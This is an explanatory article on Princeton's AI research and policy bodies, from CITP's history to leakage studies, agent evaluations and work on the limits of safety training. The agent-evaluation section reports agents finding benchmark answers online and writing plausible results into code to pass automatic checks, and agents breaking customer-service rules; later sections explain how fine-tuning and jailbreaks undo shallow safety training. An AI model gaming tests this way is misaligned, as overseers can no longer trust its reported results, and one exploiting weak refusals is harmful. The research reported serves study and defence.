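# Princeton, New Jersey as a centre of AI research and policy

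## The institutions and what each one does

Princeton is a town in central New Jersey, roughly midway between New York City and Philadelphia, and home to Princeton University. Its connection with computing predates the computer industry. Alan Turing took his doctorate at the university in 1938, and after the Second World War the mathematician John von Neumann built one of the first modern computers across town at the Institute for Advanced Study. Several organisations in and around Princeton now work on artificial intelligence (AI), and they are easy to confuse, partly because some people belong to more than one.

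At the university, the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) studies digital technology in public life, and Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) does research on large language models. The Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (the AI Lab) supported AI research across departments from 2024 until September 2026, when the university made it part of a new unit, Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS). The Institute for Advanced Study is independent of the university, with its own faculty and funding. The NJ AI Hub, a state-backed centre for AI companies and training in neighbouring West Windsor, is harder to classify. It brings together academia, government and industry, but its executive director reports to a university vice president, according to Princeton University's *Liat Krawczyk named inaugural executive director of the NJ AI Hub* (2025).

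A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, translate and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so it can carry out a task in many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

### The Center for Information Technology Policy

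CITP grew partly out of a dispute over copyright. In 2000 a consortium of music and electronics companies offered a prize to anyone who could defeat the protection on their digital music files. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, did so with several colleagues. The companies then argued that the paper the group planned to publish was itself a circumvention technology under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They eventually dropped the matter, but Felten was shocked that a law could obstruct such research, and he spent the 2001–02 academic year at Stanford Law School studying where such laws came from. This account comes from Shea's *Brave new world*, a 2010 profile of the centre in the university's alumni magazine.

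The university announced the centre in December 2005, with Felten as its first director. He thought that lawmakers were deciding technical questions without understanding the technology, and that engineers gave little thought to the legal reactions their inventions would provoke. Princeton University's *Center to address societal issues driven by technology* (2005) describes a plan for 18-month projects on subjects such as spam, medical privacy and electronic voting, each ending with a report and a briefing in Washington. The engineering school and the school of public affairs run the centre jointly. Felten saw the engineering half as its advantage over Harvard's Berkman Center, which was several times larger and much better known, but which he described to Shea as "dominated by lawyers and the legal mindset".

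In the early years the engineers mostly found security flaws in existing technology and published them. In 2006 Felten and his students showed that a copy-protection method Sony used on its discs opened security holes in customers' computers. Security staff had assumed that a laptop's working memory went blank as soon as the power went off, but in 2008 Felten and his students showed that it keeps its contents for several seconds, and for hours if someone freezes the chip, so a thief could read data from a laptop that was switched off. Andrew Appel, another Princeton computer scientist, served as an expert witness in a long lawsuit challenging New Jersey's paperless voting machines, and the centre's lounge had a voting machine hacked to play Pac-Man. Princeton CITP's blog still covers voting machines, and a 2026 post urged states and counties to buy only machines that meet the newest federal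 security standard.

Some of the early projects were tools, such as RECAP, a browser add-on that two graduate students wrote in response to the federal courts' charge of 8 cents a page for electronic documents. Court records are public, so anyone who buys one may share it. RECAP copied each purchased document to a free archive, which held more than two million documents by the time Shea wrote. The archive also revealed that courts and lawyers had failed to remove Social Security numbers and the names of minors from many files, a problem the fee had hidden. One of the students then began training software to find them.

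The centre's budget for visiting fellows, events and non-faculty staff was about $500,000 a year, partly funded by Microsoft. When Shea asked whether the centre could stay independent of such donors, Felten answered that its papers are peer reviewed and judged on their arguments. That is a fair answer about the papers, but peer review does not check which questions a centre avoids. *Tech Policy* (2024), Princeton CITP's account of its October 2024 conference, lists independence from corporate funding among the things that let academics criticise technology companies.

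Felten led the centre for thirteen years in all, with breaks to serve as a technology adviser at the Federal Trade Commission and the White House. The sociologist Matthew Salganik followed, then the engineer Prateek Mittal for a year. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, took over in July 2023. According to Princeton Engineering's *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*, he had become known for showing that companies can identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data, and for exposing web pages designed to steer users into decisions that may harm them. Under him, much of the centre's work has been on AI, including studies of how well AI systems perform and the book and essay he wrote with his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan has said that part of computer science should exist "to hold power to account".

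### How the research reaches government

At the 2024 conference, Felten repeated his old complaint that government has too few people who understand the technology. As a result, he argued, officials struggle to check what companies tell them, and policymaking becomes a negotiation among the companies. In most of its dealings with government, CITP tries to supply the missing expertise.

The most regular of them is the Princeton AI Dialogues, which CITP runs with the Washington office of the university's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). In its "policy precepts", named after Princeton's small discussion classes, officials and congressional staff work through case studies with faculty. Four rounds have drawn people from the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the White House and the intelligence agencies, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton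 AI Dialogues*. The series also briefs Congress. The December 2025 briefing covered the mental health risks of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. For April 2026, the series scheduled Narayanan, the NJ AI Hub's director Liat Krawczyk and the labour economist Harry Holzer to speak on AI and jobs. Faculty have also held working dinners with the Chief AI Officers whom federal agencies had to appoint under a 2023 executive order. These events give Princeton good access to policymakers, but it is much harder to say whether any rule or bill changed as a result, since attendance alone is not evidence of that.

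In May 2025 twelve researchers from CITP and the AI Lab answered a federal request for advice on the national AI research plan. Princeton CITP's *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University on the 2025 National AI R&D* (2025) recommends that the government fund the spread of AI through the economy as well as its invention, support open models (those anyone can download and examine), and study how AI affects work. The studies it cites on work had mixed results. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14%, and by 34% for the newer and less skilled among them. Programmers with a coding assistant finished 26% more tasks. In Denmark, chatbots cut working time by only 3% and did not change wages. The researchers concluded that the country needs longer studies across more occupations. They also asked for federal money for university computing and a shared facility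 where academics could test commercial models without fear of being sued. Both requests would benefit the researchers, but the shared facility would also help anyone who wants a check on companies that mostly test their own products.

CITP researchers and New Jersey's Office of the Public Defender have launched an AI-powered resource library, a project Governor Phil Murphy publicly backed in April 2024. The centre has also started forums for state legislators. Its fellows programme brings in visiting faculty, postdoctoral researchers and "emerging scholars" (people starting careers in public interest technology). Princeton CITP announced that applications for 2027–28 were open until 7 December 2026.

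### An example: are AI models "born secret"?

A 2025 post on the CITP blog is a good example of work that combines law and computer science. Kylie Zhang, then a master's student, wrote it with Peter Henderson, who has both a law degree and a doctorate and teaches computer science and public affairs. They ask whether a state such as California may regulate the risk that an AI model reveals nuclear secrets, or whether a 1954 law already gives that authority to the federal government.

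Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Most classified information, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. A person who communicates information covered by the doctrine with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

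Zhang and Henderson base their argument in *AI “Born Secret”?* on a case from 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public sources, and the magazine *The Progressive* was going to print the result. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that it was dangerous to put certain concepts together for the first time. A federal judge, with some apprehension, blocked the article. The case is a close parallel to language models, which are good at combining scattered public material. On this reasoning, an answer that explains how to build a bomb could be restricted data even if every fact in it came from a library.

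The analysis then depends on how a developer releases a model. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, and perhaps only a particular answer counts as secret. If it publishes the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), filtering is extremely difficult, and the company cannot recall the file once thousands of people have copied it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves might then be born secret, from the moment training put retrievable nuclear information into them. Developers would also have trouble pleading ignorance. The judge in the 1979 case more or less assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could do harm. AI companies have also published their own warnings about nuclear risks, including one from Anthropic in October 2024 that Zhang and Henderson quote.

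The problem for states is field preemption, the rule that a state may not legislate in an area that federal law fully occupies. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons, including nuclear weapons, that their models helped to create. Zhang and Henderson note that the Act has no clause preserving state authority over nuclear information, so federal law may already have displaced that part of the bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047 before any court could decide the question, then signed a related bill, SB 53, in 2025. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss both bills in *Scaling Laws*.

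The claim that the Act can cover a model's output seems sound as a reading of the statute, but there is little precedent for it. The government abandoned the *Progressive* case later in 1979, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the obvious constitutional objection is unresolved. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the text a language model generates but probably not the weights. If they are right, the born-secret doctrine is easier to defend when applied to the release of an open model, the case that worries Zhang and Henderson most, than when applied to a chatbot's answer.

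The preemption claim is weaker and cautiously worded. It covers only nuclear information, so it would not affect a state's rules on biological or chemical weapons. Liability after a disaster also differs from control over information. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal authority over nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law against a plutonium plant, and a defender of SB 1047 would have cited that ruling.

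Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set thresholds for when a model raises a nuclear question. They also want small developers to have a proper way to get models checked, since private conversations with officials work only for a handful of large companies. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the tests would come before public release. The bill resembles Zhang and Henderson's proposal, but this does not show that their post influenced it. They also question whether controlling information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear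 secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps.

### Language models, the AI Lab and the 2026 reorganisation

Unlike CITP, PLI exists to do technical research, and it needs expensive computers. The university launched it in September 2023 under Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist, after about a year of preparation that was sped up by ChatGPT's sudden popularity. Arora announced a $10 million computing budget at the launch, The Daily Princetonian (2023) reported. By March 2024 the university had a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100s, then the most sought-after chip for training AI, and was putting significant endowment money into PLI and its sister projects, according to Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024). This was a lot for an academic group, though Meta's chief executive had said that January that his company would own about 350,000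 of the same chip by the end of the year.

With that ratio, PLI could not compete on size and did not plan to. Arora saw room between closed commercial models, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and the fully open ones of the time, which he said "frankly … aren't very good". PLI planned to study how models work, build smaller ones and publish what it learned. Its publications have included work on the weaknesses of safety training. Jennifer Rexford, the university's provost, pointed to questions that companies have little reason to pay for, such as how to evaluate and govern these models. She also said it "would be a failure" if such projects needed central university money indefinitely.

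The AI Lab followed in autumn 2024 as an umbrella for PLI and two newer initiatives: AI for Accelerating Invention, on engineering and science, and Natural and Artificial Minds, on what we can learn about human intelligence from machine intelligence and vice versa. Its director was Tom Griffiths, who works on both psychology and computer science, and its associate director was Olga Russakovsky, a computer vision researcher. The Lab also offered seed grants, postdoctoral fellowships and software engineering help. Liu (2024), in *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the initiatives to start-ups, which might grow, merge into other units, support themselves or be replaced. The Lab's reach extended well beyond engineering. Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026) describes Paul Vierthaler, a scholar of Chinese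 literature, training small language models on premodern Chinese texts in the hope of catching nuances in their language.

That arrangement lasted two years. On 1 September 2026 the university announced DaIS, with Griffiths and the political scientist Arthur Spirling as co-directors. Its two "pillars" continue the AI Lab and the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning, which dates from 2014 and which Griffiths had also directed. The table follows Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026).

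| Body | Place in DaIS |
|---|---|
| AI Lab | Becomes the "Princeton AI" pillar |
| PLI and the Lab's two other initiatives | Continue under their own names |
| Center for Statistics and Machine Learning | Becomes the "Princeton Statistics and Data Science" pillar; its graduate certificate and undergraduate minor continue |
| Princeton Institute for Computational Science and Engineering; Data-Driven Social Science Initiative | Move into the statistics pillar |
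| Survey Research Center | DaIS takes over its services |

The merger mostly changes where PLI is housed. The statistics centre is no longer separate but gains equal standing with AI, at least on paper. The September announcement leaves out how the change in the table's last row affected staff. In July, the Daily Princetonian's *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units* (2026) had reported that Edward Freeland, the university's survey research director, lost his job in the merger, and that some faculty complained of little transparency or consultation.

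DaIS also adds two initiatives. Janet Vertesi, a sociologist, and Matt Jones, a historian, lead one on AI and society. Elad Hazan, a computer scientist, leads the other on AI alignment and safety, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend without causing harm. Hazan also directs Google DeepMind's laboratory in Princeton. In 2024 Arora argued that universities can help society manage AI because they are "disinterested parties", a description that is hard to apply to a safety programme whose head also runs a company's local lab. The programme may still do excellent work, and Hazan's position may give it knowledge that outsiders lack.

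### The Institute for Advanced Study

The Institute, founded in 1930, grants no degrees. Its small permanent faculty and a larger number of visitors work on whatever they choose, mostly theory, so von Neumann's decision to build a computer there was odd. The machine, finished in the early 1950s, kept its instructions in the same memory as its data, so users could give it a new task by loading a new program instead of rewiring it. His team circulated the design freely, and other laboratories built their own versions, including MANIAC at Los Alamos and ILLIAC at the University of Illinois. Researchers used the Institute's machine for weather forecasting and the physics of the hydrogen bomb. The project closed soon after von Neumann died in 1957.

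Sixty years later the Institute returned to computing with a programme on the theory of machine learning, which Arora led from 2017. It finished with a special year of visitors and seminars in 2019–20. The theorists wanted to prove what engineers knew only from experience. A typical question was why a network with far more adjustable numbers than training examples does well on new data, when classical statistics suggests that it should just memorise the old. Arora brought the same interest in mathematical explanation to PLI.

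Alondra Nelson, a sociologist on the Institute's faculty, is its main figure in AI policy. As a senior official in the White House science office, she led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of five nonbinding principles that the Biden administration published in October 2022. After returning to the Institute, she convened the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which the university counted among its collaborations in 2024.

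At CITP's conference that October, Nelson raised a different concern from Felten's, warning that officials could use national security to justify more surveillance and less openness. Most AI research now happens inside companies, where the public sees little of it, and the technology has both civilian and military uses. She noted that the government's new AI Safety Institute was gaining access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic while drawing closer to the Department of Homeland Security. Her warning also applies to proposals like the ATOMIC Act. Testing models for nuclear risk in the Department of Energy's laboratories would give the government the expertise Felten thinks it lacks, but much of what the testers learned would have to stay secret.

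## Research on testing AI systems and on the limits of safety training

Researchers at CITP and PLI have spent several years checking whether AI systems work as well as their test results suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor first studied how scientists use machine learning to make predictions, then turned to AI agents. Other Princeton researchers have studied how easily a chatbot's safety training can be undone.

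### Leakage in scientific research

To test a predictive model, researchers normally train it on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest, which stands in for the cases the model will be used on. Leakage is a flaw in which the model is built or tested with information it would not have in real use, so its accuracy looks too high. Suppose a model can correctly diagnose 60% of new patients, and a hospital tests it on 100 records, 40 of which were also in the training data. If the model has memorised those 40, it will get them all right, plus about 36 of the other 60, and score about 76% instead of 60%.

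Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers in which researchers had reported data leakage in their own fields. These papers identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields, including radiology, genomics and computer security. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which Kapoor and Narayanan last updated in May 2024, includes 648 papers in 30 fields.

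These totals are probably too low, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code behind them. They also do not show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found problems. Among the reviews on the running list, the share of papers with leakage ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research.

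Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types.

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher measures accuracy on the training data |
| Joint preparation of the data | The researcher fills in missing values using the training and test data together |
| Joint choice of variables | The researcher picks the most useful variables by looking at all the data, including the test data |
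| Duplicates | The same record is in both parts |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the fact that the patient takes blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | The training data includes events later than those in the test |
| Related cases | Both parts contain samples from the same patient, though the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test data | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, often the hardest to diagnose |

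Their most detailed evidence comes from research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a relatively simple statistical method that gives each factor, such as a country's income, a single weight. Several newer papers reported that complex models predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil wars and shared their code and data, and checked the analysis in each. Only the four that claimed a large advantage for complex models had leakage, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals.

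The usual score in this field is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen war case above a randomly chosen peaceful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported 0.94 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. With the leak fixed, it scored 0.64, slightly below the best of the old regressions at 0.68. Fixing the leak in a 2019 paper by Wang cut the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01.

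The error in the 2016 paper came from how missing data was filled in. More than 95% of the values in the test set were blank, and the software filled them in using data that included whether each case was a war, so the new values contained information about the answer. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, an earlier version of their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) reproduced the effect with invented data. They created one variable whose average differed slightly between war and peace, so that the best possible model would be right about 69% of the time. As they deleted more of the variable's values and filled them in by the same method, measured accuracy rose.

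If the filled-in values completely revealed the answer, deleting half the data would raise the score to about 85%, because the model would be right on 69% of the intact cases and all of the others. Without this leak, the score would fall to about 60%, because the model could only guess at the cases with no data.

This is a convincing correction of four papers, because Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and identified each error. It is much weaker evidence that complex models have nothing to offer political science, and they accept that machine learning will help some fields. They propose a form with 21 questions, which a researcher fills in to argue that a model is free of leakage. They report that the form would have caught all four errors, but they already knew what the errors were, and nobody can verify the answers without the code. The broader *REFORMS checklist template*, which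 followed, has 32 questions. Leakage still occurs, and *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, describes it as a recurring problem in that field too.

### Why one score says little about an agent

Agents raise similar problems. Kapoor's *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* treats both lines of work as responses to evaluations that fail to measure what matters. An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show what a run cost or how the agent got its answer, and a single run doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

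In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers recorded the cost of each run and used a language model to search some of the logs for behaviour that the scores would not reflect.

Price was a poor guide to quality. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to test and another $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. Part of the cost difference came from the scaffold, the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model. Letting models reason for longer, which also costs more, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

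The logs showed many shortcuts. In eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass the automatic checks. The researchers also found leakage in their own tests and discarded the results of a customer service agent from the benchmark's official repository, because its worked examples included real test questions. Scores also don't reflect how serious a failure is, since a web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details.

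Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took up the problem of inconsistent runs. They borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not certify a system on its average performance, and proposed twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, and whether its steps and costs are similar.
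- Robustness is how much accuracy survives when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the fraction of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can score very differently. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40 scores 1, while an agent that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it could not predict when the second would fail.

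Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability improved only moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Most models handled broken tools well but still had trouble with reworded requests. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy on average, but on the assistant tasks it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the results might differ with another scaffold.

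### CRUX and the attempt to automate research

These benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, which rules out a lot of real work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can therefore understate as well as overstate what agents can do. They propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings and studying closely what happens. Their project for this is called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first task, an agent successfully published a simple iPhone app, which takes many steps besides writing code.

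*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test from the same project. The team gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, with further money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for the conference.

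They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening ideas resembled the human authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Automated reviewers repeatedly found the drafts inadequate, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

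Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and its maker's scaffold to check whether their own set-up was the problem. That agent found better data, but it spent its money in just over two days and made no new contribution either.

The grading is the obvious weak point, because the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues admit much of this, and also that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, the faults the reviewers named were serious, such as concluding from a few failed signals that no signal could work, and the automated reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. The evaluation covered only two papers, and the human authors had months while the agents had six days, so the result is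 better evidence of how these agents failed than of how often agents would fail.

### Will newer models close the gaps?

The best objection to all this work is that the models it describes are soon out of date. Rabanser and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which is that reliability need not be measured separately because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks.

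That answer is slightly hasty, because their own formula ties consistency to accuracy well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall cannot score below 0.81 for consistency of outcomes, however its failures are spread, while one that is right 60% of the time can score as low as 0.04. More accurate models will therefore look more consistent almost automatically. The formula does not tie accuracy to robustness to rewording or to an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, so those are better reasons to keep measuring reliability.

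The evidence so far favours the objection on engineering. Before the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The evidence on research is thinner. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5's successor led a five-task benchmark of autonomous AI research with 35%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 32% and at about a fifth less cost. That is progress, but the score does not show how an expert would judge the model's work on an open question.

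Princeton researchers have also built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most models went broke, and a simple rule without AI beat nearly all of them, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. But three models made money, which suggests that this gap may not last either. Princeton's scores will soon be out of date, but the methods can be rerun on each new model, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to do that with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

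### The limits of safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the model to answer one anyway. Princeton's work on the subject began with a problem that can affect customers who mean no harm.

Many businesses take a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples. Qi and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects safety in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened the models' refusals, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets, though to a lesser extent. A company could therefore make its chatbot less safe by accident, and might not notice unless it tested the model again. Xiangyu Qi was then a doctoral student at Princeton, and his co-authors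 included Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, who also co-wrote the "born secret" post.

The finding is a problem for developers of open models. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can check the customer's data and retest the model afterwards, but once a company has published its weights, anyone who downloads them can alter the safety training without those checks. CITP researchers have recommended that the government support open models, and this is one of the drawbacks to weigh against the benefits.

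A year later the group offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The group compared versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with and without safety training, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of their answers. The safety-trained models had largely learned to begin with a refusal, and their training did much less to stop a harmful answer once it had begun. This would explain why several kinds of jailbreak work, and also why safety training is damaged by fine-tuning, which can easily change how a model opens its answers.

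Qi and colleagues propose two remedies. Developers can add training examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, so that the model learns to stop partway through an answer. They can also add a penalty during fine-tuning that strongly discourages changes to the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer freer to adapt. Both methods made the models harder to subvert in the group's tests. The penalty only helps if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it, so it can guard against accidents but does little to stop someone with an open model and bad intentions. The researchers also note that safety may have kinds of "depth" other than position in the answer.

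Later papers pursued the same idea. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmful content in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are easiest to read at the special markers that normally open the model's turn, so a developer could use the markers to check an answer partway through. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of the standard method has usually faded, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly. The measurement used 200 answers from the same kind of data as the training, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar requests, but it does suggest that developers can make safety training less shallow.

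Princeton's research on AI agents in 2025 and 2026 also examined safety failures that occur without an attacker. In the customer service tests, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents had broken rules, for example by changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and training a model to refuse harmful requests would not prevent such errors.

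Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that makes a moderate mistake (severity 0.5) in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.95, as one that makes the worst kind of mistake (severity 1) in 5% of tasks, though few companies would consider the two equally acceptable. The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. They also report frequency and severity separately, which is more useful than the combined score for anyone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds.

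## From "AI Snake Oil" to "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor reached a much larger audience with their book *AI Snake Oil* and their essay "AI as Normal Technology" than with their studies of leakage and agents. *AI Snake Oil* warns readers about AI products that do not work. "AI as Normal Technology", which is mostly about AI that does work, argues that the technology will still take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did.

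### The 2024 book

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people use the term "AI" for technologies with little in common, so the success of chatbots lends credibility to products that share only the name. They discuss three kinds of AI. Generative AI produces text or images, and they consider it useful despite its faults. Content-moderation AI finds posts that break a social media company's rules. It can do this at great scale but cannot settle disputes about what the rules should be. Predictive AI guides decisions about people by forecasting outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend. Narayanan and Kapoor define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and they find most of it among predictive systems.

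Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes *AI Snake Oil* as two books in one, with a title that fits only the part on predictive AI. Companies sell predictive AI systems to courts, employers and universities, whose purchasing staff often lack the money and technical knowledge to check the sellers' claims.

One example in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical records software maker Epic. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. For every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The program raised an alert in about 181, but only 22 of those were sepsis cases, so it missed 44 patients and sent doctors to check on 159 who did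 not have sepsis. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that never raised an alert would be right in 93% of stays.

Better data would not fix every case, because the decision can change the outcome. In the 1990s, a model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The records were correct, but those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. These problems are a strong reason to test predictive tools where people will use them, but a weaker reason to abandon them, since the doctors and judges who would otherwise decide also make mistakes.

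Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote a newsletter called AI Snake Oil. On 9 September 2025 they renamed it after the essay, which had quickly become the most influential work either had done. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they wanted to write less about present-day products and more about the medium term. They planned to expand the essay into a book, finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

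### The argument of the essay

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They contrast this view with the idea of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities and acts on its own. The essay describes what they regard as the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

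"AI as Normal Technology" begins with how quickly AI can affect the economy. Before a new method has much economic effect, it has to become a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each stage has its own pace and obstacles. The table is adapted from Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same name.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same few ideas |
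| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A product must be reliable as well as capable |
| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Safety concerns are the main reason AI adoption is slow where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed. Organisations are also slow to adapt to new technology. Factory owners gained little from electric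 motors until they rearranged their buildings and working methods to suit them.

The essay then distinguishes intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. On this view, better tools have made people more powerful over the centuries, and AI is another such tool. In chess, a human working with a machine can now do little better than defer to it, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess. Narayanan repeated the distinction in October 2026 on an episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

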